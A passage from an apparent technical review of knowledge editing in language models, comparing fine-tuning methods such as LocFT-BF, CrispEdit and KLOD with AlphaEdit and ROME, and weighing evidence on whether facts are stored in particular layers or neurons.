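AlphaEdit's ZsRE score is close to what Yang and colleagues measured (70.1% against 64.5%), so the main puzzle is why LocFT-BF fell from 99% to 70% or 25%. *CrispEdit* says its baselines use EasyEdit's code and default settings. It does not give the layer or number of epochs for LocFT-BF, or say whether the training answers ended with an end-of-sequence token, as they did in Yang and colleagues' tests.

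The most likely explanation is a missing end-of-sequence token. Under teacher forcing, LocFT-BF scored 99.7% on CounterFact in the same re-run. Since nearly all CounterFact answers are one token long, the model must have ranked the right token first for almost every edit. But it got only 10.9% right when generating freely from the question alone. Unless the two tests presented the questions differently, most of the failures must come from what the model wrote after the answer. It kept writing until it produced a full stop, a line break or an end-of-sequence token, or reached 40 tokens, and the judge had instructions to reject answers with repeated or contradictory content.

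Two other pieces of evidence support the same conclusion. In one example, a model edited with ordinary fine-tuning repeats "endangered species" over and over, as we would expect if it had never learned to stop, while the model edited with LocFT-BF gives the answer only once. *KLOD* used Yang and colleagues' own code to test LocFT-BF on 500 CounterFact edits. The model generated freely, and its answer matched the target exactly in 99.8% of cases. Extra words would have counted as errors unless they followed a full stop or line break.

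The other differences explain less. Too few epochs would have lowered the teacher-forced scores as well. The choice of layer probably matters little for reliability, since Yang and colleagues got nearly perfect scores almost anywhere in the network. A strict judge cannot be the whole reason, because exact matching is strict too. But the missing end-of-sequence token would not explain AlphaEdit's results if AlphaEdit also ran with default settings. It would have lacked the token too, yet models edited with it still answered half to three-quarters of the questions correctly without the template.

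At 10,000 ZsRE edits, LocFT-BF's success with the template fell further, to 53.5%, while AlphaEdit's fell to 0.3%. *CrispEdit* attributes LocFT-BF's decline to the limited capacity of a single layer. But Yang and colleagues made 100,000 edits to one matrix of the same model, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The method proposed in *KLOD* trains that same matrix and still reached about 90% reliability after 150,000 edits, though under teacher forcing.

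The result also depends on the model. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, the same researchers found that LocFT-BF scored much higher than AlphaEdit on all three datasets. On ZsRE with the template, for example, LocFT-BF scored 71.4% and AlphaEdit scored 7.2%.

### Fine-tuning with protected directions

Even if we accept LocFT-BF's low scores, the method with the highest scores in the template test, CrispEdit, is still a form of fine-tuning. It trains the down-projections of five adjacent layers by gradient descent. Before each update, it removes the parts of the gradient that would most change the model's predictions on a sample of Wikipedia text.

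To find those parts, it uses two matrices for each layer: *A* = E[*aa*ᵀ], computed from the activations *a* entering the layer, and *S* = E[*gg*ᵀ], computed from the gradients *g* at its output. Let the columns of *U*ᵢₙ and *U*ₒᵤₜ be the eigenvectors of *A* and *S*. The gradient *Q* is then replaced by

$$Q' = U_{\text{out}}\left[\left(U_{\text{out}}^{T}\,Q\,U_{\text{in}}\right)\odot M\right]U_{\text{in}}^{T}.$$

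The product inside the round brackets is the gradient written in terms of these eigenvectors. *M* is a grid of ones and zeros, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. An entry of *M* is zero where the product of the two corresponding eigenvalues is large, meaning that a change in that direction would strongly affect the model's predictions.

AlphaEdit's constraint is stricter than CrispEdit's because it keeps the layer's output on the preserved inputs almost fixed. A change that doesn't affect this output doesn't affect the loss on those inputs either, so CrispEdit would permit it too. CrispEdit also permits changes that alter the output, as long as they have little effect on the loss.

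The projection makes a large difference. Without it, training the same layers jointly gave 46.8% success on ZsRE with the template and lowered the GSM8K score to 50.0%. With a projection computed from just 100 Wikipedia samples, ZsRE success was 74.2% and the GSM8K score was 75.0%.

*CrispEdit* also tested ordinary fine-tuning sequentially, which provides another check on how much training order matters. Joint training did far better than sequential training on ZsRE (46.8% against 3.6%) and somewhat better on WikiBigEdit (23.3% against 13.4%). It did worse on CounterFact (12.3% against 19.1%), although the sequential run also reduced the GSM8K score to zero. These runs may have had the same stopping problem as LocFT-BF, so the CounterFact result is weak evidence against breadth-first training.

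The sequential variant of CrispEdit takes edits in groups of 100. After each group, it adds the group's *A* and *S* to running averages, so that later updates also avoid directions that earlier edits depend on. It doesn't need to store or revisit the old edits. With the template, it succeeded on 71.1% of edits from ZsRE, 66.5% from CounterFact and 66.7% from WikiBigEdit. This was slightly better than AlphaEdit on ZsRE and six to eight points worse on the other two. Its GSM8K score stayed within a point of the original level.

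### Damage to neighbouring facts

Neither the main benchmark nor the pipeline experiments measure fine-tuning's oldest weakness, its effect on neighbouring facts. Yang and colleagues consider capability a more direct and rigorous test of side effects than locality, but a model can do well on general benchmarks and still get neighbouring facts wrong.

*KLOD*, which proposes a fine-tuning method of the same name, measured both. Its locality score is the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction on a neighbouring fact is the same after editing as before. The results below are for LLaMA-3 8B after 3,000 CounterFact edits, with teacher forcing.

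| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.9 | 1.2 | 100.0 | 62.1 |
| ROME | 15.4 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 17.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3 | 59.4 | 15.8 | 25.5 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.8 | 55.8 | 1.9 | 41.9 |
| KLOD | 99.7 | 47.4 | 44.8 | 60.8 |

LocFT-BF made almost every edit but also changed almost every neighbouring prediction. Locality, the share of neighbouring predictions left unchanged, stayed near 2% when the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds. On CounterFact, then, fine-tuning still changes neighbouring predictions even when the training is breadth-first. ROME, run one edit at a time, did just as badly on neighbours and also failed to make the edits.

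LocFT-BF had better locality than AlphaEdit in some tests. On ZsRE with LLaMA-3, it scored 51.2%, compared with 36.1% for AlphaEdit, and on Qwen it scored higher on both datasets. This measure of locality is strict, because any change in the top prediction counts as damage. *CrispEdit* reports the older CounterFact measure, which requires only that the original answer remain more probable than the new one. On that measure, with LLaMA-3, LocFT-BF scored 44.6%, AlphaEdit 69.1% and the unedited model 89.4%. AlphaEdit also scored higher than LocFT-BF on the stricter measure for the same model and dataset.

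The fall in capability is harder to explain. *KLOD* used the official code and the same layer, and reported a drop from 62.1% to 41.9% on CounterFact, whereas Yang and colleagues reported a change from 57.3% to 57.1% with the same five benchmarks. The mathematics scores in *CrispEdit* agree with Yang and colleagues, and *KLOD* found no loss on ZsRE. The published settings do not explain the difference.

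Most of the damage to neighbours is avoidable. KLOD keeps LocFT-BF's layer and pipeline and changes only the loss. Let π be the probability of the wanted token, *q* the model's distribution over all the other tokens, rescaled to sum to one, and *p* its distribution at positions in the prompt. A subscript 0 marks the unedited model. Leaving out the averages over positions, the loss is

$$L=\max\left(0,\ \log\tfrac{0.85}{0.15}-\log\tfrac{\pi}{1-\pi}\right)+0.6\,D_{\text{KL}}(q_0\,\|\,q)+1.2\,D_{\text{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,p).$$

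The first term drops to zero once the wanted token reaches a probability of 85%, so training stops raising it. The second penalises changes in how the model ranks the remaining tokens, and the third penalises changes in its predictions within the prompt. The second term matters more than the other two on CounterFact, where removing it lowers locality from 44.8% to 9.2%.

This protection makes the edits generalize less well to reworded prompts (47.4% instead of 55.8%). Raising the threshold from 85% to almost 100% increases generalization to 62.4%, with locality at 19.5% and capability at 57.7%, all better than LocFT-BF. So a large part of the damage comes from ordinary cross-entropy, which does not penalize changes to other predictions. But even KLOD's best-protected version changed more than half of the neighbouring predictions.

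### Longer texts

*Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* offers evidence that does not depend on the order of training, because in its main tests the researchers edited one passage at a time and then evaluated the model. They chose the best loss, layers, components and prompt format for fine-tuning and called the resulting method FT-UKE. They compared it with AnyEdit and UnKE, two specialised editors for long texts, and with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

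On one of the two datasets, with LLaMA-3 8B, FT-UKE's answers to reworded questions scored 97.1 for word overlap with the target text, compared with 77.6 for AnyEdit and 42.4 for ROME. Its answers about unrelated material changed more than AnyEdit's (50.0 overlap with the original answers, compared with 60.2). On the other dataset, FT-UKE scored higher on both measures. Its average lead over the best specialised method grew from 6.8 to 10.8 points as the number of edits per batch increased. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit were designed for short facts, so AnyEdit is the fairer comparison. *AnyEdit++* (2026) has since adopted FT-UKE as a strong starting point and added a way to divide long passages by content.

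### Using an edited model

All these tests measure whether the model can state the edited fact when prompted in the original wording or a paraphrase, but not whether it can reason from that fact. For example, if an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model should also say that visitors pay for tickets in euros. A method could score 99% on reliability even if the edited model still answers "dollars".

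These comparisons also don't show which edits survive further training. Companies often fine-tune a model for a new task, which may change the weights that hold the edits. The forgetting in Yang and colleagues' depth-first experiment gives some reason for concern.

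## What does this say about where a model stores facts?

Yang and colleagues tried training different parts of the model to choose which ones LocFT-BF would train, without first tracing where the model stores its facts. Training worked almost everywhere they tried it, and in their slides they present this as a challenge to "localized knowledge storage".

The answer depends on what localization means. Someone who says that the Space Needle's city is "in layer 6" could mean that the weights of layer 6 hold the association (storage), that the model relies on layer 6 when it answers (use), or that changing layer 6 is enough to change the answer (editability). One of these can be true without the others. For example, the model may use an attention head to carry "Seattle" from the subject to the end of the prompt, but that head may carry the answers to thousands of other questions in the same way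 without storing any of them.

Changing a model's answer by editing a layer doesn't show that the fact was stored there either, because one layer can override another. Each layer adds its output to the model's running state, and the prediction depends on the total. Suppose layers 4 to 8 together add 5 units in favour of "Seattle", and someone then trains layer 22 to add 8 units in favour of "Paris" whenever the Space Needle is the subject. The model now answers "Paris", although layers 4 to 8 are unchanged, and undoing the change to layer 22 would bring "Seattle" back.

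Layers compute in order, so for a given prompt, an edit to a late layer cannot change any activation in earlier layers. In this example, the edit to layer 22 leaves intact any information about Seattle that the earlier layers computed.

### Training every part of the network

To decide where to train, Yang and colleagues took every layer of their three models and trained five parts of it in separate runs: the whole layer, the attention block, the feed-forward block, and that block's up-projection (the matrix that expands the incoming vector) and down-projection. LLaMA-3 8B has 32 layers, which makes 160 places. Each run made 1,000 ZsRE edits. To save computation, they measured capability on three benchmarks instead of five. The pattern was similar in all three models:

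| Measure | Best layers | Best parts |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Nearly all | Nearly all; down-projection the most stable |
| Generalization | About 3 to 8, with a smaller peak at about 20 to 25 | Whole layer, whole feed-forward block |
| Capability | Later layers, with a weaker early peak | Up-projection, down-projection |

Reliability hardly depended on which part of the model was trained, so Yang and colleagues chose by weighing generalization against capability. They gave priority to capability because training on more phrasings can improve generalization afterwards. As a general rule, they recommend training the down-projection in later layers, but of their three final choices, only the one for LLaMA-3 follows it. They trained a whole layer in Mistral and an early one in Qwen, though they report that later layers also work well in Qwen. On a further model with a different architecture,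 following the rule gave 96.3% reliability but only 40.7% generalization.

Training succeeded at most layers, even when only the attention block could change. This is evidence against localization, because training most other layers should have failed if a fact sat in one layer and an edit had to reach it there. Yang and colleagues conclude that the capacity to acquire knowledge is spread broadly across the network.

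That conclusion is about learning new answers, and it would be surprising if the network lacked the capacity to do so, because one down-projection in LLaMA-3 has about 59,000 weights for each of the 1,000 edits. The sweep does not test what happened to the old answers, so it cannot show whether the training replaced or overrode them.

The same sweep gives the older view some support. The down-projection, which locate-then-edit methods rewrite, was the most stable of the five parts, and Yang and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that this part is specialised for updating knowledge. The early peak in generalization also overlaps with layers 4 to 8, which locate-then-edit methods usually edit in LLaMA-3 8B. Yang and colleagues do not report this overlap, and it could have a cause unrelated to storage. For example, an early change passes through more of the network, which might help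 it carry over to new wordings wherever the old answer is stored.

*SCAN* (2026), another editing method, traces which components contribute to the model's answers on 1,000 CounterFact cases. In both Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-8B, these components cluster in shallow layers and again in middle-to-deep ones. This pattern loosely resembles Yang and colleagues' two generalization peaks, but the two studies measured different things in different models.

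### Does tracing show where to edit?

Yang and colleagues' sweep averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues tested whether an edit to an individual fact works better at the layer where causal tracing locates that fact. They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For many of them, tracing pointed to layers outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit.

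For each fact and layer, they calculated a tracing effect *T*, the fraction of the lost probability that returns when the clean outputs of five adjacent feed-forward blocks are put back into the noisy run:

$$T=\frac{p(o\mid \text{noisy, restored})-p(o\mid \text{noisy})}{p(o\mid \text{clean})-p(o\mid \text{noisy})} .$$

They used the token in the prompt with the largest effect. They then edited the fact with ROME at each of nine layers in turn and scored the edit by how much of the possible gain in the new answer's probability it achieved:

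$$E=\frac{p_{\text{edited}}(o')-p(o')}{1-p(o')} .$$

If tracing showed where to edit, edit success should rise with the tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's default in the paper's numbering, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

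ROME's average score in this first test was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got the same result when they scored edits on reworded prompts and neighbouring facts, and when they switched to ZsRE or to GPT-2 XL. They also tried to design an editing task whose results tracing would predict. Besides inserting a false answer, they tried erasing the true answer, strengthening it, replacing it with whatever the model outputs when the subject is noisy, and forcing the model to give the true answer despite the noise. They ran these five tasks with ROME, MEMIT, and constrained fine-tuning of one layer or five.

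On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in edit success. Adding the tracing results explained at most another 3.2%. They helped most when fine-tuning trained the model to give the true answer despite noise added to the subject, which is the task most like causal tracing. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

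Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that builds up across five or ten others. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit this would be surprising, since swapping the layers of a transformer badly damages it, and they leave the hypothesis for others to test. They still see value in causal tracing. It shows which activations carry information about the answer as the model processes a prompt, and it helped to reveal the role of early and middle feed-forward blocks at the last token of the subject. ROME also works better on average at that token than at others. They treat where the model carries a fact and where best to intervene as separate questions.

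Newer results fit this account. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared ordinary language models, including LLaMA-3 8B, with models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In both kinds of model, tracing identified early-to-middle feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token, and edits there worked best. But the best layers for editing overlapped only partly with those tracing identified, so Park and Jo chose their layers by measuring edit success directly. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that most facts share the same best layer for editing, which would explain why the layer mattered so much more than the individual fact in Hase and colleagues' regressions. Tracing may therefore be a fair guide to the general region, even though it does not identify the best layer for a given fact.

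### How much can a successful edit prove?

Researchers often test a localization claim by editing the proposed location and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a case in which this test seems to succeed but is misleading.

Wang and Veitch studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads, using questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. An earlier method trains a small classifier on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones, selects the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers, and adds a fixed vector to the output of each. When Wang and Veitch repeated this, changing the selected heads worked far better than changing random sets of 16, which often had no noticeable effect. This looks like good evidence that the selected heads encode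 truthfulness.

However, the added vectors came from the same activations that had guided the choice of heads, which might have favoured the selected ones. Wang and Veitch therefore used training to search for the best possible edit at each set of heads. They took pairs of true and false answers to the same question and trained the model to prefer the true one, but allowed only a narrow change to each layer. If *r* is the running state after the layer and *o* is the combined output of its heads, the edited state is

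$$r' = r+\langle a,o\rangle\sum_{h\in H}W_h b_h .$$

*W*ₕ is the model's own matrix for writing head *h*'s output into the running state. The learned vector *a* sets the strength of the edit for each input, and the learned vector *b*ₕ sets its direction. The edit is confined to the chosen heads because the sum covers only those in *H*.

With these better edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as training with no restriction on heads. But the same random sets that had failed before were often just as good. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five matched the unrestricted training, though none of those five had an accurate classifier.

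This is one behaviour in one model, and truthfulness may be more diffuse than a fact about a building. But for facts too, a successful edit supports localization only if equally well-optimised edits fail elsewhere. Yang and colleagues' sweep comes close to making that comparison, and edits succeeded nearly everywhere. Wang and Veitch's first result also shows how a poor editing procedure can make one location look special.

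### Choosing a place by its function

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) give the best defence of localization in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They argue that methods such as causal tracing are a poor way to choose which components to edit, because they measure only a component's effect on the final output. This favours components that extract a fact and put it into words over those that look it up. If an edit changes only the extraction, a differently worded request might still reach the old fact by another route.

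To find the lookup components, they used 1,567 athletes who each play one of three sports. They trained classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, and in LLaMA-3 8B the accuracy rose steeply across layers 2 to 8. They took the feed-forward blocks in the layers where accuracy rose to be where the model looks up the sport. CounterFact answers don't fall into a few categories, so for that dataset they first found the components that act directly on the output, then the feed-forward blocks that feed into those components.

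They edited by fine-tuning, with a loss that also preserved other facts and general text, and compared different choices of which parts to train. In one test, they trained the model to forget that basketball players play basketball. The table shows how often it still gave the correct sport, in per cent:

| Parts trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup blocks | 0.2 | 11.0 |
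| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 |
| All feed-forward blocks | 0.0 | 27.9 |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 |

Attribution patching is a faster approximation to causal tracing. Training the locations it selects looks perfect when tested with the original prompt, but the model still picks the correct sport in three-quarters of the multiple-choice questions. When Guo and colleagues gave 16 or 64 athletes a new sport instead, training the lookup blocks beat training the other locations by more than 40% in multiple-choice accuracy. They also retrained the edited models on the original sports of half the athletes and tested the other half. Up to 63% of the old answers came back in models edited at locations chosen by causal tracing, compared with about 20% in models edited at the lookup blocks.

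The advantage over training without any localization is smaller. In the table, training the whole model comes fairly close to training only the lookup blocks. In the retraining test, training the whole model, all the feed-forward blocks or even random components was competitive. On CounterFact, no method let more than 7% of the old answers return, so that test could not distinguish between the methods. Causal tracing's poor scores also don't apply directly to ROME and MEMIT, because in these experiments it often selected later components, whereas ROME and MEMIT edit earlier feed-forward blocks.

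Guo and colleagues' results are still a reason to care where an edit is made, even if an edit almost anywhere can produce the new answer. Their lookup layers in LLaMA-3 8B are nearly the same as the early layers where Yang and colleagues' edits generalized best. LocFT-BF trains layer 22 of that model, well after the point at which a classifier can read an athlete's sport, so its edits might fail on multiple-choice questions. Reworded prompts are a weaker test of this because the answer format stays much the same. None of this favours the least-squares update over gradient descent, since Guo and colleagues' own method is fine-tuning.

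### Storage that depends on the question

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, keep the idea that particular neurons matter for a fact but reject the idea that the set is fixed. A neuron here is one unit inside a feed-forward block, and a "knowledge neuron" is one that an attribution method identifies as important for the answer. For a fact with *k* wordings, let 𝒩ᵢ be the set of neurons found for wording *i*. Their consistency score is the share of all these neurons that appear for more than one wording:

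$$CS=\frac{\left|\{n:\ n\text{ is in more than one }\mathcal N_i\}\right|}{\left|\mathcal N_1\cup\dots\cup\mathcal N_k\right|} .$$

If a fixed set of neurons stored the fact, the consistency score should be close to 1. In LLaMA-3 8B, 77% of facts fell below the threshold for consistency by all three attribution methods, and those facts averaged about 0.03. Even the facts above the threshold averaged less than 0.2. The share of inconsistent facts was 55% in LLaMA-2 7B and 42% in GPT-2.

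Chen and colleagues then tried to erase facts by setting the relevant weights to zero. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA-3, removing the neurons for one wording achieved a success score of 0.34 on that wording but only 0.04 on others. Removing the neurons for every wording raised the score on other wordings to 0.40. But it also lowered the score for preserving unrelated answers from 0.90 to 0.50 and doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text.

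They propose that the neurons are tied to the query rather than the fact, and that attention selects which ones to activate. In support, they found that suppressing the strongest attention scores sharply reduced the activity of the neurons for the current wording but had little effect on those for other wordings.

Attribution methods are noisy, so Chen and colleagues relaxed their score by not requiring a neuron to appear for every wording. A larger limitation is that different wordings could use different neurons within the same few layers. The result is therefore evidence against a fact being stored in a fixed set of neurons, but it doesn't settle whether facts are stored in a particular range of layers. It also suggests one possible reason why an edit trained on a single wording can be almost perfectly reliable and still generalize poorly.

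### Telling storage from editability

Getting the new answer after an edit doesn't show where a fact is stored, so one further test is to try to recover the old answer. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a single mask on many ROME or MEMIT edits at once. The mask sets between 4.5% and 15.3% of an edited weight matrix to zero, depending on the model and method. When they applied it to edits not used in training, the model again preferred the original answer to the new one in 68% to 82% of cases. A mask shared by all facts can hardly contain the individual answers, so the model must have kept most of them. Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edits make later layers attend too strongly to the edited signal, which suppresses the old fact without erasing it.

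Locate-then-edit methods may therefore also override facts rather than rewrite them, even though they choose their layers in order to rewrite facts. But the result does not show where the old fact is stored. ROME and MEMIT add a change to the existing matrix, so the original association could survive in that matrix as well as elsewhere.

Researchers can also check whether the model processes an edited fact like one it learned in training. In one example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a ROME edit at layer 17 changes Elon Musk's birthplace to Germany. "Germany" becomes the model's top prediction by layer 24, whereas in the unedited model nothing associated with South Africa enters the top ten until layer 39. This is a single case, but we would expect this result if the edit bypassed the model's usual process for recalling facts.

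Disabling part of a model tests whether the model needs that part. If the part stores a fact, disabling it should remove that fact and leave others intact, and disabling a similar part elsewhere should not affect the fact. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) applies this kind of test to a model with an addressable memory divided into separate experts. For each fact, one expert carried 93% to 98% of the weight when the model read its memory, and intervening on the wrong expert left recall intact. The study also checked whether the model used the same expert when the fact was one step in a two-step question. Ordinary language models are harder to test this way because later layers can partly compensate for a disabled one. If the model still recalls a fact, it may have stored a second copy, or the disabled layer may never have held the fact.

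Researchers could apply these tests directly to fine-tuning by training the same edits into layer 5 of one copy of LLaMA-3 8B and layer 22 of another. They could then compare how easily the old answers return and how well each copy uses the new ones in multiple-choice and two-step questions. If the model looks facts up in its early layers, the layer-22 edits should do worse on both measures, even if both sets of edits are equally reliable on the original prompts. If storage is spread evenly through the network, the two copies should perform about equally well.
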